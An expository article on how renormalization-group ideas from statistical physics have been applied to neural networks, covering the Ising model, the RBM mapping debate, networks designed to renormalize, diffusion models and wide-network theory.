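# The renormalization group applied to deep learning, scaling laws and interpretability

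## What the renormalization group does in physics

The renormalization group (RG) is a method from theoretical physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. Each step begins with coarse-graining, which replaces many fine-scale variables with fewer variables that summarise them. Rescaling then expresses the result in the units of the coarser description, so that the step can be repeated. Over many steps, some features of the original system grow in importance and the rest fade. The name came from particle physics, and Kenneth Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), traces it to a 1953 paper by Stueckelberg and Petermann. Wilson's 1971 papers turned the idea into a general method of calculation.

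Since 2013, researchers have applied the renormalization group (RG) to neural networks. They have used it to explain why deep networks work, to calculate how very wide networks behave, to account for the power laws that relate a model's error to its size, and recently to propose ways of interpreting trained models. Only some of this work uses RG's mathematics rather than an analogy to it. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the mathematics does in physics, where the standard example is a magnet.

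### Magnets near the critical point

The Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising introduced in the 1920s, represents a magnet as a grid of spins. Each spin s is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and only neighbouring spins interact. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. K is a coupling, a number that sets the strength of one kind of interaction. Here it equals the interaction energy divided by the temperature (in suitable units), so K is small in a hot magnet and infinite at absolute zero.

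When K is small, a spin affects only nearby spins, so the correlation length, the distance over which two spins tend to agree, is short. As the magnet cools towards its critical temperature, below which it magnetizes spontaneously, the correlation length grows without limit, but the small fluctuations remain. Wilson's article *Problems in Physics with Many Scales of Length* (1979) describes a sea of mostly up spins with islands of down spins in it, lakes of up spins on the islands, and so on down to the single spin. Water behaves similarly at its critical point, about 647 kelvin and 217 atmospheres, where droplets and bubbles of every size mix and the fluid turns milky.

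Most physical theories work because they can isolate one range of scales. A theory of ocean waves, for example, can ignore molecules. At a critical point a theory cannot do this, and enumerating every configuration is infeasible because even a patch of 100 by 100 spins has 2^10,000 of them. The older approach, mean-field theory, averages over fluctuations as if only those at the atomic scale mattered. It correctly predicts that a critical point exists but gets the numbers wrong. For example, just below the critical temperature T_c, the magnetization varies as (T_c − T)^β, where β is a critical exponent. Mean-field theory gives β = 1/2, while measurements in three dimensions give about 1/3.

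### Block spins and Wilson's method

Kadanoff (1966), in *Scaling Laws for Ising Models Near Tc*, divided the lattice into cells, each much wider than the lattice spacing and much narrower than the correlation length. He assumed that the spins in a cell mostly line up, so a single up-or-down variable can stand for the whole cell, and that these block spins interact only with their nearest neighbours. The blocks then form another Ising model, with its own effective temperature and magnetic field. From this Kadanoff derived seven relations among nine measurable exponents, though he called one of the relations more doubtful than the rest. He could satisfy all seven with values within about two and a half standard deviations of the known results for three dimensions. The relations left two exponents free, and the argument gave no way to calculate them.

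Wilson's method averages over fluctuations in a thin band of the shortest wavelengths present, while holding all longer ones fixed. This gives a new energy function for the remaining fluctuations, with altered couplings. The method then expresses every length in units of the new shortest wavelength, so that the next step has the same form as the last. The path that the couplings take as the steps repeat is the RG flow. In three dimensions, a deliberately crude version with only two couplings gives 0.6 for the exponent ν, which governs how the correlation length diverges. This is closer than mean-field theory's 0.5 to the measured value, which Wilson quotes as about 2/3.

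Physicists call the fine-scale end of a flow the UV (ultraviolet, for short wavelengths) and the coarse-scale end the IR (infrared). A description's cutoff is the finest scale it includes. For a magnet on a lattice, the cutoff is the lattice spacing, which grows with each renormalization step. Work on neural networks sometimes reverses the direction. In its renormalization roadmap, the AI safety research organisation PIBBSS puts a network's initial representation at the IR end and its optimized one at the UV end, reasoning that learning adds structure.

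### The Ising chain, worked in full

In one dimension the whole procedure fits in a few lines and needs no approximation. The version here follows MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes. Take a row of spins with coupling K and no magnetic field, keep the odd-numbered spins, and sum over the even-numbered ones. This kind of coarse-graining goes by the name of decimation. The spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so summing over its two values gives

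exp[K(s₁ + s₃)] + exp[−K(s₁ + s₃)] = 2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₃)].

The result is 2 cosh 2K when s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 when they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃, together with a constant factor A, reproduces both values if A·exp(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A·exp(−K′) = 2. Dividing one equation by the other gives exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The surviving spins therefore form another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. The flow from K = 1 is as follows.

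| Steps taken | K | tanh K | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.762 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.580 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.336 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.113 | 0.46 |

The correlation between spins r sites apart in the chain is (tanh K)^r, which gives the correlation length in the last column, −1/ln(tanh K). Squaring tanh K doubles the logarithm and halves the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings. The physical length is unchanged because the surviving spins are twice as far apart.

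A fixed point is a set of couplings that an RG step leaves unchanged. For the chain this requires tanh K = (tanh K)², which holds only when tanh K is 0 or 1, at K = 0 (infinite temperature) or infinite K (absolute zero). Every finite K flows to zero, where the spins are independent. Cooling the chain only increases the number of steps this takes. At K = 10 the correlation length is about 240 million spacings, and 26 steps are enough to bring K down to about 1. The chain has no phase transition at a finite temperature, because that would require a finite K at which the correlation length is infinite and so remains infinite after any number of halvings. The exact solution of the model, which uses a different method, gives the same result.

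In 1975 Nelson and Fisher also removed two spins out of every three and checked that steps of different sizes combine consistently. The steps cannot be undone because the discarded spins are gone, so strictly speaking the transformations form a semigroup rather than a group.

### Why two dimensions are harder

On a square lattice, one can colour the sites like a chessboard and sum over the spins on the black squares. Each black site has four surviving neighbours, and summing over its spin gives 2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)]. As MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* points out, because all four spins enter this expression in the same way, the new description must couple spins that face each other across the removed site as well as those that are now nearest neighbours, and it must include an interaction among all four. The original model had none of these extra couplings.

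The University of Mississippi's *The 2-Dimensional Ising Model* (2014) gives the new nearest-neighbour coupling as ¼ ln cosh 4K, the diagonal one as ⅛ ln cosh 4K, and the four-spin one as ⅛ ln cosh 4K − ½ ln cosh 2K. At the exact critical coupling, K ≈ 0.441, these are 0.275, 0.137 and −0.036. The next step starts from all three and generates more couplings, over longer distances. This continues without end, so any practical calculation has to truncate the list.

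The choice of truncation can determine whether the calculation finds a phase transition. If one drops both new couplings, K′ is smaller than K at every positive K, and the square lattice appears to have no transition. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 shows that it has one. If one instead adds the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour coupling, the rule becomes K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K, which has a fixed point at K ≈ 0.507, some 15 percent above the true critical value. Under this rule, a coupling that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.570 and then 0.598, towards full order, while one that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.425, 0.390 and 0.341, towards disorder.

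Wilson warned that an RG transformation may have no fixed point, and that a simple approximation can show one even when the full transformation has none. This happens with plain decimation in two dimensions, and Sathwik and Krauth (2025) explain why in *Thermodynamic integration, fermion sign problem, and real-space renormalization*. Decimation leaves the surviving spins unchanged, so the correlation between any two of them also stays the same. At a fixed point, neighbours on the coarse lattice must have the same correlation as neighbours on the fine one, although they are farther apart. The correlation therefore could not depend on distance, but at a real critical point it falls off as a power of distance. Kadanoff avoided this problem by tying each new spin loosely to the old one in its place instead of setting the two equal.

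Wilson applied the repaired version with 217 couplings according to his 1979 article, or 418 according to his Nobel lecture, and obtained exponents within about 0.2 percent of Onsager's. Fifty years later, the calculation is still not routine, and Sathwik and Krauth call it notoriously difficult to reproduce. They located the fixed point for a model with two couplings. For the fourteen couplings that Wilson listed as dominant, they showed only that their sampling method should work. They also remark that physicists have used RG on lattices of spins mainly for teaching, and cite Maris and Kadanoff's *Teaching the renormalization group* (1978). In *Renormalization group using tensor networks* (2025), Rychkov sees nothing fundamentally wrong with the approach but calls it challenging to implement.

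Wilson had earlier spent years trying and failing to derive a transformation with a small, fixed number of couplings. He made progress once he accepted that arbitrarily many couplings would appear and asked which of them mattered.

### Relevance, exponents and universality

Suppose each renormalization step coarsens lengths by a factor b. Near a fixed point, a small perturbation in a suitable direction is multiplied by b^y at every step, where the number y depends on the direction. With b = 2, five steps make a perturbation 32 times larger if y = 1 and shrink it to 1/1024 of its original size if y = −2. Physicists call a perturbation relevant if it grows and irrelevant if it shrinks. If y = 0, it is called marginal, and a finer calculation is needed to determine how it behaves. For the Ising magnet, the relevant perturbations are a change of temperature away from the critical value and an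 external magnetic field. The shape of the lattice is irrelevant. A coupling that is irrelevant in this technical sense may still be large and may matter a good deal at short distances.

The number y also yields a critical exponent. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. One step divides the correlation length ξ, counted in current spacings, by b, and multiplies t by b^y. Hence

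ξ(t) = b·ξ(b^y t), and after n steps ξ(t) = bⁿ·ξ(b^(ny) t).

When n is large enough that b^(ny) t is about 1, the system is far from critical and its correlation length is a modest number of spacings. The original correlation length is bⁿ times longer. Since bⁿ is about t^(−1/y), the original correlation length is proportional to t^(−1/y), so ν = 1/y.

An RG calculation can be inaccurate if it relies on approximations. For the square lattice, the truncated rule has a slope dK′/dK of 1.449 at its fixed point, and the chessboard step stretches the lattice spacing by b = √2. This gives y = ln 1.449 / ln √2 ≈ 1.07 and ν ≈ 0.93, where the exact value of both is 1. Other shortcuts are less accurate. One that MIT works through, which shifts the unwanted bonds onto the ones it keeps, gives y = 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.93 in three, where the accepted value is about 1.59.

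The flow explains universality, which means that systems with different fine details share the same large-scale behaviour. Two magnets with different crystal structures start from different couplings. If the differences lie only in irrelevant directions, they shrink as the steps repeat, and at their critical temperatures both magnets flow to the same fixed point. Their exponents agree because they depend only on the slopes at that fixed point. The argument extends to fluids, because a full or empty cell of space corresponds to an up or down spin, and the difference in density between liquid and gas corresponds to the magnetization. A fluid at its critical point and a three-dimensional magnet whose spins point along a single axis therefore share the values β ≈ 0.33 and ν ≈ 0.63.

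Systems in the same universality class share critical exponents but generally have different critical temperatures, which depend on microscopic details. Magnets can belong to different classes because the exponents change with the number of spatial dimensions and the number of directions in which a spin can point. A claim of universality is therefore a claim that a particular list of details does not affect the exponents, and each detail can be tested separately.

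### What a claim about a neural network has to specify

Neural networks have no lattice or temperature in the ordinary sense, so anyone who applies RG to them must define the structure that a magnet already has. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to use RG as the basis for tools for understanding trained models, but they do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict field-theory sense. They ask how any RG-like scheme coarse-grains, what description results, and which measurable quantities that description bears on. Comparing their questions with the Ising chain gives four things that anyone making an RG claim about networks has to specify.

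1. What plays the part of scale. In the chain it is the distance between spins. For networks Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, among them the length of text in view, the noise level in an image generator and the ranking of patterns by the strength of their correlations, and these need not line up with one another.
2. What each step discards. Decimation removes every second spin, and the rule is explicit. "The network throws away irrelevant detail" is not yet a rule, and it uses "irrelevant" in the everyday sense unless someone has measured a y.
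3. Whether there is a rescaling step. Without one, the descriptions before and after have different forms, and there is no way to compare their couplings. Fixed points, relevance and exponents then have no definition, and what remains is compression.
4. Which observables the step preserves. Decimation leaves the correlations among the surviving spins exactly as they were, along with the total over all configurations from which the thermodynamic quantities follow. Variational RG, the version behind an early comparison with deep learning, makes a similar demand through its trace condition. Training a network to label images imposes no such condition by itself, so a claim of this kind has to name the quantities that survive coarse-graining and show, by proof or measurement, that they do.

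## Formal mappings, and networks built to renormalize

In *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, Bény (2013) compared network depth with scale in physics. He turned MERA, a layered scheme for representing quantum states, into an algorithm for learning ordinary probability distributions. He reported no experiments, and he warned that images, unlike magnets, probably do not come from an energy function with only local interactions.

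A year later, in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) made the much stronger claim that one kind of deep network and one kind of RG are the same procedure in different notation.

### The mapping

The network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM models a probability distribution with two layers of units, each unit taking the value +1 or −1. The visible units v hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units h help to model them. The energy of a joint configuration is

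E(v,h) = −Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ − Σ cᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ,

and its probability is p(v,h) = exp(−E)/Z_E, where Z_E makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights w connect visible units to hidden ones, and no connections run within a layer. Training adjusts w, b and c so that p(v), the sum of p(v,h) over all hidden configurations, comes close to the distribution P(v) of the data. The hidden units' values then serve as data for a second RBM, and so on up the stack.

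The RG is a variational scheme that Kadanoff developed in the 1970s for cases where exact coarse-graining is out of reach. It starts from fine spins v with distribution P(v) = exp(−H(v))/Z, and attaches coarse spins h to them through a function T(v,h). Summing over the fine spins gives the coarse spins an energy H′ of their own:

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v,h) − H(v)).

The function T encodes the coarse-graining rule. The trace condition requires that Σ_h exp(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v, which makes exp(T) the probability of the coarse configuration h given the fine configuration v. The coarse spins then depend on the fine spins without changing the fine spins' distribution. Usually no manageable T meets the condition, so physicists choose a T with adjustable parameters and tune them to minimize the difference between the free energies, −ln Z, of the coarse and fine systems.

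Mehta and Schwab connect the two with a single definition, T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h). Substituting it into the equation for H′ cancels H(v) and leaves

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(−E(v,h)) = Z_E·p(h).

So the renormalized energy of the coarse spins is the energy that governs the RBM's hidden units. The algebra is correct, but as Mehta and Schwab note, it does not depend on the form of E, so it covers any Boltzmann machine. It also holds for a machine with random weights, so it does not depend on training. Any connection between RG and *learning* must therefore come from the trace condition.

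### The Ising experiment

Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack on simulated 40 by 40 lattices of the two-dimensional Ising model. The coupling was 0.408, which puts the model slightly above its critical temperature. At that coupling, the exact solution gives a correlation length of about 7.5 lattice spacings. The layers had 1600, 400, 100 and 25 units, and the architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours.

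After training, each hidden unit responded mainly to one compact patch of the lattice. Patches within a layer were similar in size and grew from layer to layer, much as Kadanoff's blocks do. Reconstructions from the 25 units in the top layer reproduced the large regions of up and down spins in individual samples, at a compression ratio of 64.

The patches are suggestive, but the training method favoured them. Mehta and Schwab added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and made it strong enough that units could not connect to everything in the layer below. Because only nearby spins are strongly correlated, a hidden unit limited to a few connections naturally connects to a compact patch. They also did not trace an RG flow by measuring a coupling at successive layers. For the one-dimensional chain, they did exhibit a network whose layers follow the decimation rule, but they set its weights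 by hand and acknowledged that it has no information about half of the visible spins.

### An explanation without RG, and an objection

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, offered a different account of why networks succeed. A million-pixel greyscale image can take 256^1,000,000 values, so specifying an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would take more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Networks classify such images with only millions of parameters, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the structure of the data. They define the energy of a data point as minus the logarithm of its probability. In physics, this energy tends to be a low-order polynomial (typically of order 2 to 4) with local interactions and symmetries.

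Their example is a series of n air-pressure readings from a microphone. If the energy is a quadratic function of the readings, it has (n+1)(n+2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501 for a thousand readings. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 remain. If the coefficients are also the same at every moment, only 3 remain. A small network can compute such polynomials, because four hidden neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

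On this account, depth helps because the world generates data in stages. For example, a few cosmological parameters determine the density fluctuations of the early universe, which determine the background radiation, which determines what a satellite records. Lin and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier can undo this chain one stage at a time, and that combining the stages into one layer can require far more neurons. Multiplying 32 numbers takes 160 neurons in a deep network and 2³², about 4.3 billion, in a network with a single hidden layer.

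Lin and colleagues regard RG as a special case of this distillation of information, but deny that an RBM performs it. In statistical physics, an "exact" RG step usually means one that preserves the partition function Z, and therefore the free energy. They began their objection by constructing a counterexample, a joint system of fine and coarse variables that has the right Z but the wrong distribution for the fine variables.

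A single spin shows how this works. With H = 0, the spin is up or down with probability 1/2, and Z = 2. We then raise the energy of the down state by ln 3, attach a hidden spin that does not interact with the visible one, and shift all energies by a constant so that the total Z is 2 again. The free energy has not changed, but the visible spin is now up with probability 3/4.

Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they had never claimed that preserving the free energy was enough. Their mapping relies on the stronger trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In the one-spin case, Σ_h exp(T) is 3/2 when the visible spin is up and 1/2 when it is down. Its average is 1, so the free energy is preserved, but the trace condition requires it to be 1 in both cases. They conceded that an "if and only if" in the 2014 paper, which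 equated the two requirements, was a typographical error.

The reply disposes of the counterexample. Lin and colleagues answered in a later version of their paper that the trace condition does not make something a renormalization either. Two systems that do not interact satisfy it trivially, so a cat would count as a renormalized dog as long as the two stay apart. (They write the condition without its H(v) term, but the argument also works with the correct form: choose a T that depends on h alone.)

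### What the trace condition requires

Inserting Mehta and Schwab's T into the trace condition shows how much it demands:

Σ_h exp(T(v,h)) = (Z_E/Z) · p(v)/P(v).

Apart from a constant that one can absorb into the energy, this equals 1 for every v exactly when p(v) = P(v). The trace condition therefore holds if and only if the model fits the data perfectly. This is true of any model with hidden variables, whatever they represent. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by constructing a joint distribution that satisfies all the equations of the mapping even though its hidden and visible units are completely uncorrelated.

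An RBM cannot be quite that degenerate. Its visible units interact only through the hidden ones, so an RBM that fits a magnet must use its hidden units. But it need not use them to coarse-grain. For example, an RBM can represent a closed Ising ring with K = 0.66 by placing one hidden unit on each bond, with weight 1 to the spins on either side. Summing over the hidden units is the decimation step from K = 1 to K = 0.66 in the earlier table, so this RBM reproduces the ring exactly and meets the trace condition. Summing over the visible spins instead leaves the hidden units in a ring of the same length with the same coupling, so the RBM has not coarse-grained the ring. Decimation would have halved the number of spins and lowered K to 0.35.

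The mapping has no criterion for what the hidden units should keep. In physics, the user supplies one by choosing which quantities to study, such as magnetization or specific heat. Unsupervised training on raw data has no such criterion, which is why Lin and colleagues class renormalization with supervised learning. They make an exception for MERA, the scheme that Bény adapted, because its network structure forces the solution to have the form of an RG flow.

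### Tests on trained machines

Training might lead an RBM to renormalize even if the mathematics does not force it to. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, looked for a flow of temperature. They trained an RBM with 100 visible and 64 hidden units on 10 by 10 Ising lattices at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then passed fresh lattices repeatedly from the visible layer to the hidden layer and back, and used a separate network to estimate the temperature of the results.

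Lattices that started at temperature 0 approached the critical temperature, about 2.27, within several passes, while those that started at 6 took about 50. Those that started near the critical temperature stayed there. This is the reverse of an RG flow, which leads away from the critical temperature. The result also depended on the set-up. With 225 hidden units, the flow went past the critical temperature towards infinity. With machines trained only on hot lattices, the flow drifted to the hot end, and with machines trained only on cold lattices, it drifted to the cold end.

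Iso and colleagues conjecture that critical lattices attract the flow because they contain structure of every size, and so combine the features of all the training temperatures. In support, they found that the flow still approached the critical point when they left the two nearest temperatures out of the training data. The existence of a fixed endpoint has a simpler explanation, since passing back and forth between the layers is essentially the standard way to draw samples from an RBM. After enough passes, the samples no longer depend on the starting point and follow the distribution the RBM has learned, so the endpoint reflects the training set. Unlike renormalization, this procedure never reduces the number of spins or rescales anything.

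The temperature reading is itself a crude description of a state. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models* (2020) reproduced the flow towards the critical temperature, but found that the network used to measure temperature gave near-critical readings for states with very different magnetizations.

De Mello Koch and colleagues used a sharper test, the rate at which correlations fall with distance. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins a distance r apart falls as r^(−2Δ), with Δ = 1/8. The product of a spin with the sum of its four neighbours has Δ = 1, so its correlations fall faster and test finer structure. They trained an RBM with 81 hidden units on 1.2 million lattices. The lattices its flow produced matched the first exponent well, but estimates of the second never converged, although ordinary simulated lattices of the same size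 gave 1.02 ± 0.04. The flow therefore reproduces the coarse structure of a critical magnet but not its finer structure.

De Mello Koch and colleagues then tested Mehta and Schwab's proposal directly, treating each layer of a stack as one RG step. The correlations between hidden and visible units supported it in part. Most hidden units correlated with a compact patch of the lattice, as block spins do, though some had more than one patch. The temperatures did not support it. Three block-spin steps gave temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, roughly doubling each time. In a stack with layers of 4096, 1024, 256 and 64 units, the temperature jumped after the first hidden layer and then stopped changing when the input was at or below the critical temperature. When the input was hotter, the temperature fell between the second and third hidden layers. De Mello Koch and colleagues still found the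 similarities encouraging. But temperature is a relevant coupling, and its failure to keep growing after one step is a serious problem for a proposed RG flow, which the evidence from correlations does not outweigh.

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, compared RG with deep networks using relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They calculated it for Ising models under decimation and for random feedforward networks as a function of depth. In both, it rose steadily and levelled off, whether or not the system was near a critical point. The resemblance therefore does not extend to sensitivity to critical points, the feature that makes RG useful. Any repeated processing that loses information could produce a similar curve without being RG.

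### Networks designed for the job

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, supplied the criterion that the 2014 mapping lacked. They divide the lattice into a small block V, a buffer zone around it, and the distant environment E beyond the buffer. A network with parameters Λ sets the coarse variables H according to a probability P_Λ(h|v), and training adjusts Λ to maximise the mutual information

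I(H:E) = Σ P_Λ(h,e) ln [P_Λ(h,e) / (P_Λ(h)P(e))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The buffer excludes short-range correlations. A coarse variable that ignores the block, as in the example of the cat and the dog, has zero mutual information.

For example, in the Ising chain, let the block be two adjacent spins, the buffer the next spin to the left, and the environment all the spins further left. One candidate for the coarse variable records whether the two spins in the block agree. This determines the energy of their bond, but it is statistically independent of the environment, so it scores zero. Another candidate copies the left spin of the pair. At K = 1 its correlation with the nearest environment spin is 0.58, so it scores about 0.26 bits. The direction of the spin therefore scores higher than the agreement between spins, and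 it is also what decimation keeps.

On the two-dimensional Ising model, training with this objective produced Kadanoff-style block spins, and Koch-Janusz and Ringel extracted the model's critical exponent from the resulting flow. They also applied the method to the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a lattice so that each site belongs to exactly one domino. The right coarse variable there is an "electric field" built from the arrangement of the dominoes, rather than an average of them, and the method found it without prior knowledge of it. These results are stronger evidence of RG than receptive fields are, because the objective defines in advance what each step must preserve. They show that a network can find a good coarse-graining rule when it is trained to find one.

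Another design avoids discarding anything. Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, built a network from invertible layers. Each layer transforms small blocks of variables, passes some of the results upward and sets the rest aside as independent noise. Running the network backwards turns noise into configurations of the physical system, from coarse structure to fine. Because every layer is invertible, the probability of any configuration x follows exactly from that of the corresponding noise z:

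ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The determinant accounts for how much the transformation stretches or compresses volume. With exact probabilities, one can train against a known energy function and obtain the renormalized energy of the variables at each level. The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) notes two uses on the Ising model: identifying independent collective variables and speeding up Monte Carlo simulation. RGFlow (2025) applies a related design to φ⁴ theory, where each lattice site carries a continuous value instead of an up-or-down spin.

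In these networks, the designer sets the hierarchy of scales by choosing the wiring, which determines which variables pass upward. The network learns how to transform each block so that the variables left behind are close to pure noise.

### Diffusion as renormalization

Diffusion models, which generate images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to them, have a closer mathematical tie to RG than RBMs do. The tie is through exact RG, the continuous form of Wilson's band-by-band averaging, in which Polchinski's equation describes how the probability distribution changes. Cotler and Rezchikov (2022), in *Renormalization Group Flow as Optimal Transport*, proved that this equation is a gradient flow, meaning that the distribution always moves in the direction that reduces a certain relative entropy fastest. The distance between two distributions is measured here by how much probability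 must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The equation for how noise spreads in a diffusion process has the same form.

A noising process can therefore be an RG flow if its noise removes short wavelengths before long ones. A model that learns to reverse it starts from the coarse description and adds finer and finer detail. The model draws plausible details at random and does not recover the lost ones, so this is consistent with the rule that RG steps have no inverse.

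Standard diffusion models add noise of equal strength at every wavelength, so whether short wavelengths vanish first depends on the data. In photographs they generally do, because broad patterns carry more of the variation than fine ones. The same process would not coarse-grain data by length if the variation were not concentrated in broad patterns.

### From construction to ordinary training

Each successful construction relies on its designer knowing something about the system, such as which sites are neighbours, how large a block should be, or which wavelengths to remove first. De Mello Koch and colleagues point out that for general data it may not be clear what spatial locality means. The constructions prove that neural networks can carry out RG, much as Lin and colleagues' theorems prove that small networks can represent the functions that matter. Neither proof covers what gradient descent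 finds when a network isn't trained to renormalize. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this criticism of Lin and colleagues, and argues that the interesting question is how networks find the functions that recognize a dog from its pixels. In RBMs trained on magnets, the best-understood data available, training has so far found compact patches and the right large-scale correlations, but not the flow of temperature that RG predicts.

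## Calculations for wide networks and scaling laws

The experiments on RBMs tested whether a network renormalizes its data. Another line of work treats the network itself as a statistical system and uses RG to calculate how it behaves. These calculations become feasible when the network is very wide.

### The Gaussian process limit

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called its preactivation, and then applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function. Before training, the weights are random. A sum of many independent random terms is nearly Gaussian, so the network's outputs approach a Gaussian distribution as the layers grow infinitely wide, which is called the Gaussian process limit. In this limit, a single function, the kernel K(x, x′), describes the whole ensemble of random networks. The kernel is the average product of the outputs for inputs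 x and x′, and a large value means the network treats the two inputs as similar.

In this limit the kernel also determines what a network learns. Its eigenmodes are patterns over the inputs, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of decreasing eigenvalue λ_k. Suppose the network trains on P examples whose labels carry noise of variance κ. If the target function contains pattern k with strength y_k, the trained network reproduces it with an average strength of

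y_k · λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P).

With κ = 1 and P = 100, the network learns 91 percent of a pattern whose eigenvalue is 0.1 and 9 percent of one whose eigenvalue is 0.001. It learns half of a pattern whose eigenvalue is at the learnability threshold, λ_k = κ/P. More data lowers the threshold, so the network can learn finer patterns. The formula is an approximation that works best when κ is large. In practice κ is often the ridge parameter, which the user sets to control how closely the network must fit its labels.

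An infinitely wide network of this kind is simple, but the essay *Renormalization Redux* points out that it cannot learn new features, because its weights stay close to their initial values.

### Depth as scale

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, calculate how the distribution of preactivations changes from one layer to the next. For a single input, let K be the average squared preactivation in a layer. In the infinite-width limit,

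K_next = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z)²⟩,

where σ is the activation function, C_b is the variance of the biases, C_W is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width, and the brackets average over a Gaussian variable z with variance K.

The ReLU activation function passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This removes half of the average of z², so ⟨σ(z)²⟩ = K/2. Without biases, each layer therefore multiplies K by C_W/2, and the signal keeps a constant size only at C_W = 2. Over 50 layers, K shrinks about 200-fold at C_W = 1.8, where the factor is 0.9, and grows about 117-fold at C_W = 2.2, where the factor is 1.1.

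Roberts and Yaida call this tuning "criticality". They also require that small differences between two inputs neither explode nor vanish. Each layer multiplies the squared difference by C_W times the average squared slope of the activation function. The slope of ReLU is 1 for half of the values and 0 for the rest, so the factor is again C_W/2 and the same choice of C_W satisfies both conditions.

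Other activation functions behave differently at criticality, and the book sorts them into universality classes.

| Class | Examples | Behaviour of K with depth at criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | ReLU, linear | Keeps its initial value |
| K* = 0 | tanh, sin | Falls towards zero as a power of depth |
| Half-stable | SWISH, GELU | Approaches a non-zero value as a power of depth |
| None | sigmoid, softplus | No critical tuning exists |

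For small z, tanh² z is about z² − ⅔z⁴, and the Gaussian average of z⁴ is 3K². With C_W = 1 the recursion becomes K_next ≈ K − 2K², so after ℓ layers K is about 1/(2ℓ), whatever its initial value. The same calculation for sin gives 1/ℓ. K therefore decays as the same power of ℓ for both functions, with different prefactors, much as magnets in one universality class have the same critical exponents but different critical temperatures.

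At finite width n, the preactivations are no longer exactly Gaussian, and neurons in the same layer become statistically dependent. The squared preactivations of two neurons have covariance V/n, and in a critical ReLU network the book's recursion adds 5K² to V at every layer. After 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, the average squared preactivation varies by about 50 percent from one random initialization to another. With 10,000 neurons per layer, it varies by about 16 percent. Because the effect grows with depth, Roberts and Yaida classify the coupling behind it as relevant. The size of the effect depends on the ratio of depth to width, which they call the cutoff of their theory. Here "cutoff" refers to where the approximation stops being reliable, rather than to the finest scale that a description includes.

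They call the sequence of recursions "representation group flow", with the input as the UV end and the output as the IR end, and they present averaging over earlier layers as the same operation as Wilson's averaging over short wavelengths. Both average over some variables to find the distribution of others. But Wilson's method removes the fine part of a single field and leaves fewer variables describing the same system, while each layer of a network has its own neurons, often as many as the layer before. Averaging over earlier states is a way to follow any random process that runs in steps.

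There is also no separate rescaling step. The closest equivalent is the choice of C_W, which keeps the signal at a fixed size. But C_W is a property of the network that its designer sets, whereas in Wilson's rescaling the analyst changes the units. A critical network is also tuned to preserve differences between inputs, which is nearly the opposite of discarding detail. The recursions still give definite and useful numbers. These results do not depend on the comparison with RG, since earlier papers had obtained part of the infinite-width analysis by other techniques, as Roberts and Yaida acknowledge.

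### Networks as fields

A field theory in physics assigns a probability to every configuration of a field, which has a value at each point in space. An ensemble of neural networks similarly defines a probability distribution over functions, since each network has an output for each input. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner developed this correspondence in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020), which Greenspan and colleagues count among the earliest frameworks of its kind. Infinite width corresponds to a free field, whose modes do not affect one another. Finite width adds interactions, and for a network with one hidden layer the leading interaction is inversely proportional to the width.

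Erbin, Lahoche and Samary applied RG to this correspondence with methods that do not require weak interactions. Researchers have not settled what should count as scale. *Renormalization Redux* contrasts Roberts and Yaida's book, where the flow runs through the layers, with the work of Halverson and his co-authors, where it follows a scale in the space of inputs. Much of the recent literature works in the other direction, using networks to construct physical theories. One work cited in *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) derives string theory from infinitely wide networks.

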